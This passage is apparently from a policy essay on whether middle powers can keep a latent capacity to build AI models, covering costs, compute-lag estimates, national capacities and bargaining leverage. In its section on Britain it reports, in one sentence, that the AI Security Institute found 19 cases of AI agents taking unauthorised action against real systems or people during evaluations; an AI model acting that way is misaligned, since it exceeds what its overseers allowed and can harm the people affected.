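The staff budget covers only about 3,000 people. Some 150 senior researchers would earn $5 million to $8 million a year each, because the project could not offer them shares in a company about to go public. Leicht thinks the project could produce a first model, a few months behind the leaders, within months of the first data centres opening, and a frontier model about two years after the launch. He does not expect any of this to happen, because he thinks governments are too cautious to risk $500 billion on an uncertain technical project. He writes that they will probably have to manage their dependence on American models.

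*Three theses on AI value capture*, by the economist Luis Garicano and Saa-Requejo, proposes a much smaller plan, in which middle powers jointly fund an open-weight model and keep it one or two steps behind the frontier. The paper argues that developers cannot lock in their customers, because changing supplier takes only a small technical adjustment, and that cheap open models limit what the leaders can charge. The Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million tokens (the word fragments that models produce), against $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. As long as this competition lasts, most of the gain goes to firms that use AI well. A shared model would help to sustain the competition and provide a fallback if Washington rationed access.

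Garicano and Saa-Requejo do not give a budget for the model. They think it is probably affordable, partly because private investment in AI in China came to only $12.4 billion in 2025, against $286 billion in the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding, so the comparison understates the cost of catching up. A reader of their essay also objected that if models are becoming cheap and interchangeable, Europe has little reason to pay for another one. The best answer is that the model is insurance in case other models stop being cheap.

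Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, propose a partnership to build frontier models, with a few central laboratories and shared rights to the models. They project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. They think that existing European commitments of more than €20 billion could support a serious start, although keeping up would take much more.

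These sums are a small fraction of Leicht's mainly because they cover one training run and one cluster. He also counts the experiments that researchers need before a successful run, the agents that write their code, salaries and political costs. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that a leading developer may pay for several runs and clusters in a year. They are also optimistic about talent, reporting that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who moved to American companies long ago, and a widely cited researcher may not know how to train a frontier model today.

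Brookings proposes that middle powers share the largest training runs and data centres while each keeps control of its own applications. It recommends concentrating on AI for hospitals, railways, power grids and similar systems, where a buyer may care more about who controls the software than about its price. It estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years and concedes that available European and national funds could provide only tens of billions.

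Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers four strategies. A state can specialise in a part of the supply chain that others need, as the Netherlands does with ASML. It can align with a superpower on negotiated terms, as the United Arab Emirates did by joining the American data-centre project Stargate. It can share costs and bargaining power with other countries. Or it can hedge by combining foreign suppliers with some domestic capacity, which Chatham House considers suited to Japan and Singapore. This is a looser sense of hedging than the nuclear one, because the state uses all its suppliers and keeps none in reserve. Chatham House does, however, recommend that hedgers set aside money and arrange substitute suppliers in advance. AI latency draws on both sharing and hedging.

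### Whether a smaller plan is theatre

Leicht calls anything short of the full project "sovereignty theatre". He considers two possible futures. If the United States keeps the best models for itself and a few favoured buyers, and those models decide economic and military contests, a country with a weaker model loses anyway. If access stays open, the country does better to buy the best models than to pay for its own. He also expects following to become harder, because followers cannot distil models they are not allowed to use, while the leaders speed up their research with their own coding agents.

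This argument is strongest for a government that knows which future it faces, but governments do not know. Garicano and Saa-Requejo defend their shared model as an option under uncertainty, because members would have something to use if access is rationed and would still have ordinary infrastructure if it isn't. Frederike, criticising a different proposal for securing frontier access, points out that a government can err by ignoring a dangerous scenario or by spending billions on one that never arrives.

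Other futures lie between Leicht's two. Access may lapse for a few weeks, or Washington may allow banks but not foreign ministries to use a model. In such cases a weaker model would be enough for much public work. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority looking for fraud. Existing models can compare files and pick out anomalies, and the authority's main difficulty is justifying each adverse decision in law and defending it on appeal. An older model would keep that office working, but it would do much less for a team defending a power grid against attackers with better models, a danger Leicht stressed in his earlier essay. His charge is therefore convincing for security work, where a fallback has to match an opponent, but much less so for routine administration.

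Abecassis and colleagues partly agree with him. They say that investment in a partnership is "not all-or-nothing", because trained staff, datasets and data centres would be useful even if the partnership never reached the frontier. But they think only models able to compete at the frontier would free the members from dependence. Ward-Jackson and McBride aim only for Europe to be able to "keep the lights on" in a crisis.

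### Nuclear components and their AI counterparts

Chips are the closest counterpart to fissile material. They are scarce and hard to make, outsiders can estimate how many a country has, and a supplier cannot simply recall them after delivery. But a state with uranium and centrifuges can make its own fissile material, whereas no middle power can yet make leading AI chips without American technology. Brookings mentions Rapidus in Japan and Samsung in South Korea as possible regional sources but does not expect them to close the gap. There is also no AI equivalent of one bomb's worth of plutonium, because the computing power needed for a "good enough" model depends on the training methods and on how good the alternatives are. Chips also become outdated within years, while plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

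Unlike a store of plutonium, a data centre usually has other users, so a government that wanted to train a model in an emergency would have to take chips away from companies or scientists. A downloaded open-weight model is more like a bomb's finished components, because even a state that is years from being able to train a model can use it almost at once.

The AI equivalent of weapons know-how is a team that has trained large models. Its knowledge becomes outdated sooner, because bomb physics is long settled, while AI methods change every few months and the leading companies keep many of them secret. But AI engineers can keep their skills current much more easily by openly building useful products, whereas warhead designers have no civilian work that teaches the same skills. The greater risk is that the engineers leave, since American companies can pay them far more than a public laboratory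 can.

Delivery means getting the model to the people who need it. A missile has to work only once, whereas a model needs enough chips to answer millions of requests every day. Chatham House notes that European governments and companies rely mostly on American cloud providers, so a European model might have to run on the infrastructure of the country that caused the crisis. Officials who practise switching suppliers are like armed forces that train with a weapon before they have it.

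The agreed trigger corresponds to nuclear doctrine. A nuclear hedger can leave its threshold vague, because only one government has to decide that the country's survival is at stake. An AI coalition would need a rule clear enough for several governments to act on together. But a supplier can restrict access in small steps, such as delaying a new model for foreigners, slowing their service or offering them a weaker version, and each step would probably seem too minor to justify seizing a data centre.

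### Who has the capacity in late 2026

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) adopts the threshold in a Californian law, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. At the end of July, Mistral and Cohere both fell below it. Large 4, which came out later, also appears to fall below it on a rough calculation. Running 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips for two months at about a third of their top speed would perform roughly 2 to 4 × 10^25 operations. The threshold measures only computation, and a developer with better methods could get a stronger model from the same amount.

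The computing power that middle powers have, or have plans for, varies widely:

| Holder | Nvidia chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer | 5,448 | Running |
| Germany's JUPITER supercomputer | 24,000 | Running |
| Mistral, France | 13,800 | Financed in March 2026 |
| Noetra, Japan | About 27,500 | Planned |
| South Korean government and companies | More than 260,000 | Announced in October 2025, for delivery over several years |
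| Each proposed EU "gigafactory" | More than 100,000 | Out to tender |
| Leicht's coalition | About 3 million | Proposal only |

These chips belong to different generations, so the numbers are not directly comparable. A middle power does not need millions of them to train a useful model. Mistral trained its previous flagship, Large 3, on 3,000 chips of an older type, according to Franzen. Britain and Germany each have more chips than that in a single public machine, though scientists are using them. Neither country has a large national company with a team that has trained such a model.

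France has that team in Mistral, and its model is good. Large 4 scored 19.7 per cent on a hard private coding test, just ahead of the best Chinese open-weight model tested, according to Mistral. Human graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5's answers to Large 4's on 78 per cent of coding prompts. Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*, describes the $830 million loan that pays for Mistral's new chips. Samsung later led a €3 billion investment, part of it for training, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The company plans up to 1 gigawatt of European capacity by 2030, and ASML, Capgemini and other customers have bought some of it in advance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, points out that these data centres do not exist yet. Even with them, Mistral would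 depend on Nvidia for chips and, according to Brookings, partly on Microsoft for finance and customers.

South Korea has the widest range of developers. Its government supports several competing groups of companies. The research group Epoch AI included eight South Korean models in its list of notable models for 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones. Four more joined the list in the first half of 2026, according to ministry figures that Brookings cites. South Korean companies also produce much of the high-speed memory that AI chips need, so the country is the only middle power with both competitive models and a large part of the hardware supply.

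Japan's Noetra project is more specialised. It is building models for robots and factories, where Japanese firms have decades of operating data that American developers lack. It has 44 investors, including the bank MUFG, and companies such as Sony, Honda and SoftBank are taking part in the research. The models would be valuable in peacetime, but it is not obvious that they could replace a general-purpose assistant in a ministry after a cutoff. The project plans to use American chips, which Washington could refuse to license before they arrive.

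Britain's strength is in testing. In July its AI Security Institute reported 19 cases in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people during its evaluations, according to Schwab and colleagues. An institute that can run such tests could probably judge which open-weight model was safe to adopt in a hurry, but it would still need to hire people who have trained one. Chatham House puts private investment in AI in Britain at $4.5 billion in 2024, about one twenty-fourth of the American total.

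The European Union's plans could change the position of Germany and the smaller members, but they are running late. Abecassis and colleagues expected five gigafactories by 2027. The European Commission opened the tender, for up to seven sites, only on 30 July 2026. The plans include up to €10 billion of public money, and the Commission hopes to raise at least €20 billion from private investors. According to Brookings, member states are still competing over where the computing should go, whose company should lead and who should pay.

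## Whether a capability short of the frontier keeps its value

A crude atomic bomb can destroy the centre of a city however many better bombs the enemy has. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki is primitive by today's standards, but a state that could build and deliver one would still be dangerous to attack. Enemy missile defences can reduce such a bomb's value, but only slowly. An AI model may lose value much faster, because for some purposes its value depends on how far it trails the best model in use elsewhere.

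Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of weapon, whereas AI has uses across the economy and is developing fast and unpredictably. If a state keeps AI in reserve while the technology develops fast, whatever it could build in an emergency falls further behind the best models. But because AI has so many uses, falling behind may make the state's model useless for one purpose and hardly matter for another.

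### Measuring the lag

The gap can be expressed in years by using effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses this measure because a unit of computation today can produce results that took two or more units a year ago. Let R be the frontier developer's effective compute divided by the state's, and let g be the factor by which the frontier developer's effective compute grows each year. The state's model then matches the frontier as it stood some years ago, when the leader had R times less than it has now:

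lag in years = log(R) / log(g)

Suppose the leader has 20 times the state's effective compute and multiplies its own by ten every year. The state is then log(20) / log(10), or 1.3, years behind. Through a national effort, the state increases its effective compute tenfold in 18 months. The leader grows about 32-fold over the same period, so its advantage rises from 20 times to 63 times, and the state falls six months further behind, to 1.8 years. If the state had scaled up a hundredfold, the leader's advantage would have fallen to 6.3 times and the lag to 0.8 years. To stay 1.3 years behind, the state would have had to grow about 32-fold, as the leader did.

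### Real figures for R and g

Those inputs are only illustrative. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast training methods improve. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They used model families trained with the same recipe at several sizes, such as Meta's Llama 2, to estimate how much capability extra computation adds by itself, and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. They concluded that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The uncertainty is very wide, from no fall to fiftyfold, because the three Llama families they used produced quite different estimates.

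Growth in computing power is easier to observe. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fourfold a year. Neither figure measures how fast individual training runs are growing, since companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments.

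Figures Anthropic published on 4 December 2026 suggest that training runs need not grow much. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Mistral and Cohere are also below 10^26, but that alone does not put them far behind.

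backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more. Nesov uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.

Training Mistral's Large 4 probably took about 3 × 10^25 operations, a third of 10^26 and a tenth of Nesov's figure. Nobody outside the companies knows how far apart their methods are. If Mistral's were a year behind, the gap would be six times larger, making R about 20 measured against 10^26 or about 60 against Nesov's figure.

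| How the frontier grows | g | Lag if R = 20 | Lag if R = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only methods improve | 6 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |
| Training runs also grow as fast as chip sales | 15 | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |
| Training runs also grow as fast as Anthropic's spending | 24 | 0.9 years | 1.3 years |

A given gap in effective compute means a shorter lag when the frontier moves faster, because the leader was at the state's level more recently. But the state then has to grow just as fast to avoid falling further behind.

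### How far behind the open-weight models are

Tests of finished models give shorter lags than this calculation. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general capability index. In April, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy than the developer's because CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and some of them were not public.

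The size of the gap depends on the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent on three sets of competition mathematics, nearly as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On difficult hacking puzzles it scored 32 per cent to GPT-5.5's 71, and on rewriting programs in another language 44 per cent to 78. Over all the tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times better, based on the difference between the models on CAISI's scale. Because the gap varies by task, Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating it as a single distance.

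Later estimates are similar. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that in August Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October, and about seven months in September on a test of working out furniture assembly from photographs. The best scores on the furniture test rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, so a seven-month lag there was large. These results come from different tests at different dates, so they do not show whether the gap is closing.

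At g = 15, a lag of four to eight months corresponds to an R of only about 2.5 to 6. Mistral says Large 4 narrowly beat the best Chinese open-weight model it tested on coding, so an R of 20 is probably too high for Mistral as well. The gap is most likely this small because followers learn from the leaders' published methods and distil their models, which puts them less than a year behind in methods. In *The Great AI Game*, a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) compares this to a rubber band that keeps pulling open models back towards the frontier. Späth expects it to last only until companies can stop others from replicating their models.

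### What the formula leaves out

Effective compute is a poor guide to what a developer can do after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index and GPT-4o scored 127, a difference due mainly to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. These figures from Kaplan's article appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the difference between GPT-4o and o1 equals about thirteen months of progress at the frontier.

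A state that was good at reinforcement learning could therefore catch up a lot without a larger base model. But it would need suitable tasks to train on, and Anthropic alone runs thousands of these training environments. A count of operations also leaves out the computing power used for data, experiments and synthetic text made by other models. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

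A model's results also depend on how much computing power it gets while it works. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. A state might have a fairly recent model but lack the computing power to run it long enough on difficult tasks, or to run enough copies of it.

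The formula assumes a constant g, and Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test whether efficiency improves at the same rate for large runs as for small ones. The leader's position is also uncertain, because the tests compare public models. Anthropic's strongest unreleased model scored 186.3 in November, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. That is a lead of about six months at 14 points a year, or three months at last summer's faster pace. The published lags therefore understate how far followers are behind the models that leading companies use internally.

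### When the goal stays fixed

A state that wants a particular capability, regardless of what the leaders have, is in a much better position. If the necessary computation falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years. The 4,000 chips that trained Mistral's Large 4 would finish that training run in four to nine days. At the ninefold rate that Ho and colleagues found among the most efficiently trained models, it would take 1.2 × 10^24 operations. At the bottom of their range, the requirement would not fall.

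Keeping up with the frontier gets more expensive each year. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, or nearly sixfold every two years. But a latent AI state can reach a fixed standard more cheaply and quickly each year, provided it learns the new methods.

That proviso matters because many of the methods are secret. METR, an American group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The sixfold gain is an estimate for the best public models, many of them from companies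 that share little about their methods. A state that learned only from published work would probably gain less, or take longer to gain as much.

The Anthropic statement suggests that middle powers already have enough chips for a serious training run. Each of the 24,000 chips in Germany's JUPITER supercomputer can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so at a third of its top speed the machine would need about five months for 10^26 operations. That is slow for an emergency, but a government can at least requisition a supercomputer, which it cannot do with methods it does not know.

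### What decays and what others can withhold

A state that does nothing falls a year further behind every year. Suppose g = 15, with methods improving sixfold and computation growing 2.5 times each year. A state that kept its methods current but never bought another chip would fall four months further behind each year. If it bought chips at the world's pace but kept its old methods, it would fall eight months further behind. On Ho and colleagues' own capability scale, the state with a fixed set of chips would fall about five and a half months further behind each year. If methods improve much more slowly than sixfold a year, buying chips matters more than keeping methods current.

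Old chips are less useful for running AI agents than for training. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The newest chips can evidently run many more agents with the same nominal computing power, so a reserve bought in 2024 would have fallen behind newer chips fastest at serving a model to many users, which is what most governments would want it for.

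Engineers who keep training models can keep up with new methods, but they increasingly depend on AI agents to do so. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its systems, and Anthropic staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as they would without AI. Both figures come from Anthropic's own essay, as reported in 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*. A European laboratory that works with American coding agents would lose them in the cutoff it was preparing for, so it would have to build the replacement more slowly. Open-weight agents would soften the loss. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

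Foreign suppliers can also reduce what they sell without announcing a cutoff. Leicht points out that they can use the chips that serve foreign customers to train new models or serve customers at home instead, and that they can always claim a shortage that no contract covers. A government would find it hard to tell a real shortage from pressure. A reserve of domestic chips helps even if the state never trains a model, because the state can run a downloaded one on them.

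Nobody can take back a downloaded model, but new releases may stop. Leicht doubts that American companies can afford to give away their best work, and thinks China might stop once other countries depend on its models. The stored model would then fall another year behind the frontier each year. If it was six months behind when releases stopped, and the state could train a new one 1.1 years behind, as in the table at R = 20 and g = 15, training from scratch would be worthwhile only after about seven months, when the stored model became the worse of the two. A state that could improve the stored model, as the permanent laboratory proposed by Ward-Jackson and McBride would do, could benefit much sooner.

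### Whether the option can expire

Japan's plutonium will still be usable in a bomb decades from now. A state's option to build advanced AI could lose its value while its chips and engineers were still in place, if the model they could build was no longer good enough for a crisis. This would happen fastest if AI began to do most of the research on new AI, because the leader could then use its models to build better ones faster than anyone else and keep widening its lead.

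Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) said that an AI system able to design its own successor might arrive within two years, though it was not inevitable. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December that progress might speed up without larger training runs as AI takes over more algorithm research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic sells AI to software engineers and has reason to present it as powerful. But METR's own tests of public models also showed that the skills useful for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

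The lag in years would be slow to reflect such a change. Suppose the leader's yearly growth jumps from tenfold to a hundredfold while the state keeps scaling tenfold, starting from R = 20. After a year, R has risen to 200, but the lag is still 1.3 years because the leader passed the level of the state's new model before it sped up. A government that watched only the lag would miss the change. To detect it, the government would need to know R, which depends on information the leader keeps secret.

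A slow decision would do more harm in such a period. Each month a coalition spent arguing about whether its agreed trigger had been met would multiply R by about 1.2 at tenfold growth and by nearly 1.5 at hundredfold growth. Six months of argument would raise R from 20 to 63 in the first case and to 200 in the second.

The evidence so far suggests a smaller effect. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from mid-2026, estimates that AI made engineers at the leading companies about 1.6 times as fast but raised the overall pace of AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The overall gain is smaller because new algorithms also require computing power for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data. At 1.2 times the old pace, a state that had been keeping up would fall about two months further behind each year, which would be a nuisance but would not end the option.

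Figures from the autumn are harder to interpret. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026, but that progress on the Epoch index had not sped up as much. The improvement in loss may not have reached finished products yet, or it may make little difference to the skills the index measures.

The supply of chips may also slow the leaders down. The main frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and have outgrown the total by taking a larger share of it. Once they hold most of it, they can grow only as fast as factories produce chips. A deliberate slowdown would have a similar effect. Amodei (2026) argues for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least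 six weeks. If the leader's growth fell to fivefold a year and the state still scaled tenfold, R would halve every year. But a slowdown that bound all developers would also hold the state back.

On this evidence, a capability short of the frontier is more likely to lose value gradually over the next year or so than suddenly. This judgement relies partly on estimates by people outside the companies, who could not see most of the relevant data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. It also plans to let independent evaluators check such figures. If other companies did the same, a coalition could decide to start building when the figures changed sharply, without waiting for an export order.

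### Which uses need the best model

A lag behind the frontier matters most to users whose opponents have a better model, such as traders or a team defending a power grid. It matters less to a tax office, which has no such opponent. Leicht points out that high-frequency trading firms already pay for advantages measured in microseconds, and he expects small differences in AI to matter in the same way across many industries. He also thinks governments could fall behind their own citizens, who would use strong models to produce more filings and legal challenges than officials could read.

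Garicano and Saa-Requejo think most organisations would gain little from replacing a six-month-old model with the newest one. The United States began a programme in 2009 that spent $27 billion on digitising hospital records, and more than a decade later doctors were spending about half the day filling them in. The technology worked, but hospitals had not reorganised around it. Their argument is persuasive for the next few years, particularly for administration. It does not answer Leicht's point about competition, since a foreign firm that had reorganised and had the better model would beat one that had only reorganised.

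Only some military uses of AI keep their value without a frontier model. Ukraine has drones with onboard cameras and chips that can lock onto a target after the enemy has jammed the radio link. Späth treats such capabilities as within reach of states without frontier models. In choosing targets across a whole war, however, an army with a weaker model might still do the work, but more slowly than its opponent. American planners used a system built partly on Claude to select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026.

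In cyber defence, the risk of relying on an older model depends on the attacker. Criminals who use open-weight models have nothing that the state cannot also download. A hostile government with a closed model some six months ahead could find flaws that the state's own model would miss. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software in its first tests. Foreign users of a product benefit when its supplier repairs such flaws, but a government's own defenders have to protect the software it wrote for itself.

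| Use | What success depends on | Effect of a model a year or two old |
|---|---|---|
| Checking tax files, translating, sorting cases | Staff, law and procedure | Small |
| Guiding a drone to its target | Small models running on board | Small |
| Selecting targets during a war | Speed relative to the enemy | Serious against a well-equipped enemy |
| Defending government software | Finding flaws before attackers do | Small against most criminals, serious against a leading state |
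| Trading and AI research | Staying ahead of competitors | Most of the value lost |

Even work with no opponent can come to depend on a recent model. If a hospital lets an AI agent handle referrals from start to finish and gives its clerks other jobs, it cannot fall back on an older model that needs a person to check each step. Few organisations have gone that far. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a survey showing that agents still account for less than a tenth of activity in nearly all business functions. As that share grows, a fallback model that would have kept a ministry running in 2026 may no longer be enough, and officials will find out only if they regularly test their services on it.

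## What a latent AI state could bargain with and whether the leader would allow it

A fallback model that keeps a tax office running is useful to the government that owns it, but it may not make Washington any more careful about cutting that government off. A threat works only if it endangers something the other side values. Nuclear latency gave states leverage because other governments feared they would build a bomb, whereas an AI model that trails the best by several months is much less frightening.

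### What it could threaten

Deterrence by proliferation, Fuhrmann's term for threatening to build the weapon if others cross a line, carries over most directly to AI. A middle power would tell its supplier that it would build its own model if it lost access. States have used the nuclear version on friends as well as enemies. *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann, 2025) reports that in 1973 Spain, which had not yet joined NATO, showed Henry Kissinger a study indicating that it could build a bomb quickly. Spain was in effect asking for more protection. As vice-president, Joe Biden used Japan's latency to pressure China, telling Xi Jinping that Japan could build nuclear weapons "virtually overnight" if Beijing did not help to restrain North Korea.

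Such a threat fails if the listener does not mind the result. Fuhrmann points out that Trump has in the past endorsed a Japanese bomb, and that the threat would lose its force in Washington if this became American policy. A threat to build an AI model already has this weakness. An American administration has little reason to fear a French model half a year behind the American ones, and might welcome an ally's spending on Nvidia chips.

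The threat of a delayed attack deters less with AI than with nuclear weapons. A latent AI state would have to build a model after a quarrel began and then use it to do harm, presumably by hacking. The leader's defenders would have a better model and could find most of the same flaws first. A threat by Canada or Germany to attack American networks over lost access to a product would also not be believable.

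It is easier for a state to create doubt about whether it has advanced AI than about whether it has nuclear weapons. British and American weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by catching radioactive particles in paper filters, and the Modern War Institute at West Point expects no comparable signal when someone first runs a superintelligent system, one that surpasses people at every intellectual task. In the early 1990s the CIA put the chance that North Korea already had one or two bombs at 50 per cent, and this uncertainty may have made some American officials more cautious in the crisis of 1994. But doubt helps a state only if others think it could have the capability, and hardly anyone would suspect a country with a few thousand chips of having secretly overtaken OpenAI.

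All three threats work by punishment. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* also describes deterrence by denial, in which the defender makes the unwanted act less likely to succeed, as a missile shield does. AI latency mostly offers denial. A government with a working substitute loses less if a supplier cuts it off, so the supplier gains less by threatening to do so. In the inequality for nuclear threats, (p − q) × d × C > B, a substitute lowers B, the challenger's gain, and leaves C, the harm the challenger would suffer, almost unchanged. An oil reserve protects an importer in the same way. Ward-Jackson and McBride claim that AI latency brings both resilience and deterrence, and their claim about resilience is better supported.

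### What the leader stands to lose

The leader's most obvious loss would be customers. Brookings calculates that public authorities in the European Union spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, and proposes that they commit a share of it in categories such as defence and telecommunications to suppliers from a coalition of middle powers. American companies would then lose sales in peacetime, far more than they would lose to a reserve model that ministries use only in a crisis. During a cutoff the leader has already given up the sales, so a latent state can threaten only that its customers will not come back. That threat is weak if changing supplier is as easy as Garicano and Saa-Requejo believe, because customers could easily return.

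The leader might also lose some control over who has capable models, especially if the new developer published its weights. At present this loss would be small because Chinese companies already publish models of similar quality, but it would grow if they stopped.

Governments would be most reluctant to give up a strategic lead, and that is where a hedger threatens them least. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, but a state that stays six months or a year behind puts only itself at a disadvantage.

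The leader therefore has little to fear from AI latency, which makes it easier to tolerate but less useful in bargaining. A middle power that wants concessions from Washington needs something else it can withhold, and most proposals focus on the supply chain.

### The dispute over chokepoints

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that one country or company controls. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay on AI strategy for middle powers, attributes a chokepoint's leverage to the latent risk that its owner will use it as a weapon. In that sense a chokepoint is another form of latency, except that the capability already exists and the leader already depends on it.

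Ward-Jackson, who co-wrote the AI latency proposal, wants middle powers to pool their bargaining assets. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht's $500 billion plan, he adopts a list that Judith Dada published in *The Economist* after the June order. The Netherlands would contribute ASML, South Korea its high-speed memory, Japan its semiconductor equipment, Canada and Norway energy, Germany industrial data, and Britain talent and security expertise. They would bargain for guaranteed access to frontier models. If the bargaining succeeds, the members save $500 billion. If the coalition falls apart, they have learned at little expense that it would not have survived the larger project. If the bargaining works for a while and then fails, they can use the same alliance to build a frontier model.

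The ASML case is discouraging, as Ward-Jackson admits. ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, so no middle power is likely to hold a stronger position. IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* reports that Washington's October 2022 controls on chipmaking exports to China at first left out etching technology, which was added only after Dutch companies complained. Meanwhile, the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop selling China ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines too. It argued that Chinese firms could make advanced chips by combining them with other technologies, mostly American etching tools. In June 2023 the Dutch government agreed to restrict the most advanced of these machines. By then Washington had brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations.

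Ward-Jackson attributes this to "escalation dominance", meaning the United States can move a dispute about chip machines into security, finance or trade, where the Dutch are weaker. In *The Limits of Leverage* he adds that having ASML has probably brought more pressure on the Dutch. ASML also sells a small number of very expensive machines to a few buyers, so losing any large market would damage the company. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* emphasises that export control is a national power within the European Union, and that Washington prefers to deal with one capital at a time. The United States also has a rule that extends its controls to some foreign products made with American technology, and the Netherlands has no equivalent.

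The Dutch and Japanese governments would face another obstacle if they threatened to withhold machines from American customers. According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, they cannot on their own control exports of goods that the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international regime for exports with military uses, does not cover. They could change their laws, but that would give the United States time to respond.

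Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* takes the opposite view, arguing that the balance of leverage would shift overnight if the Dutch merely signalled that their controls on sales to China were conditional. The Dutch would be threatening to sell to America's rival, without having to cut off supplies to American factories. This threat might work better because the sales would earn ASML money, but it would also be the quickest way for an ally to lose its standing.

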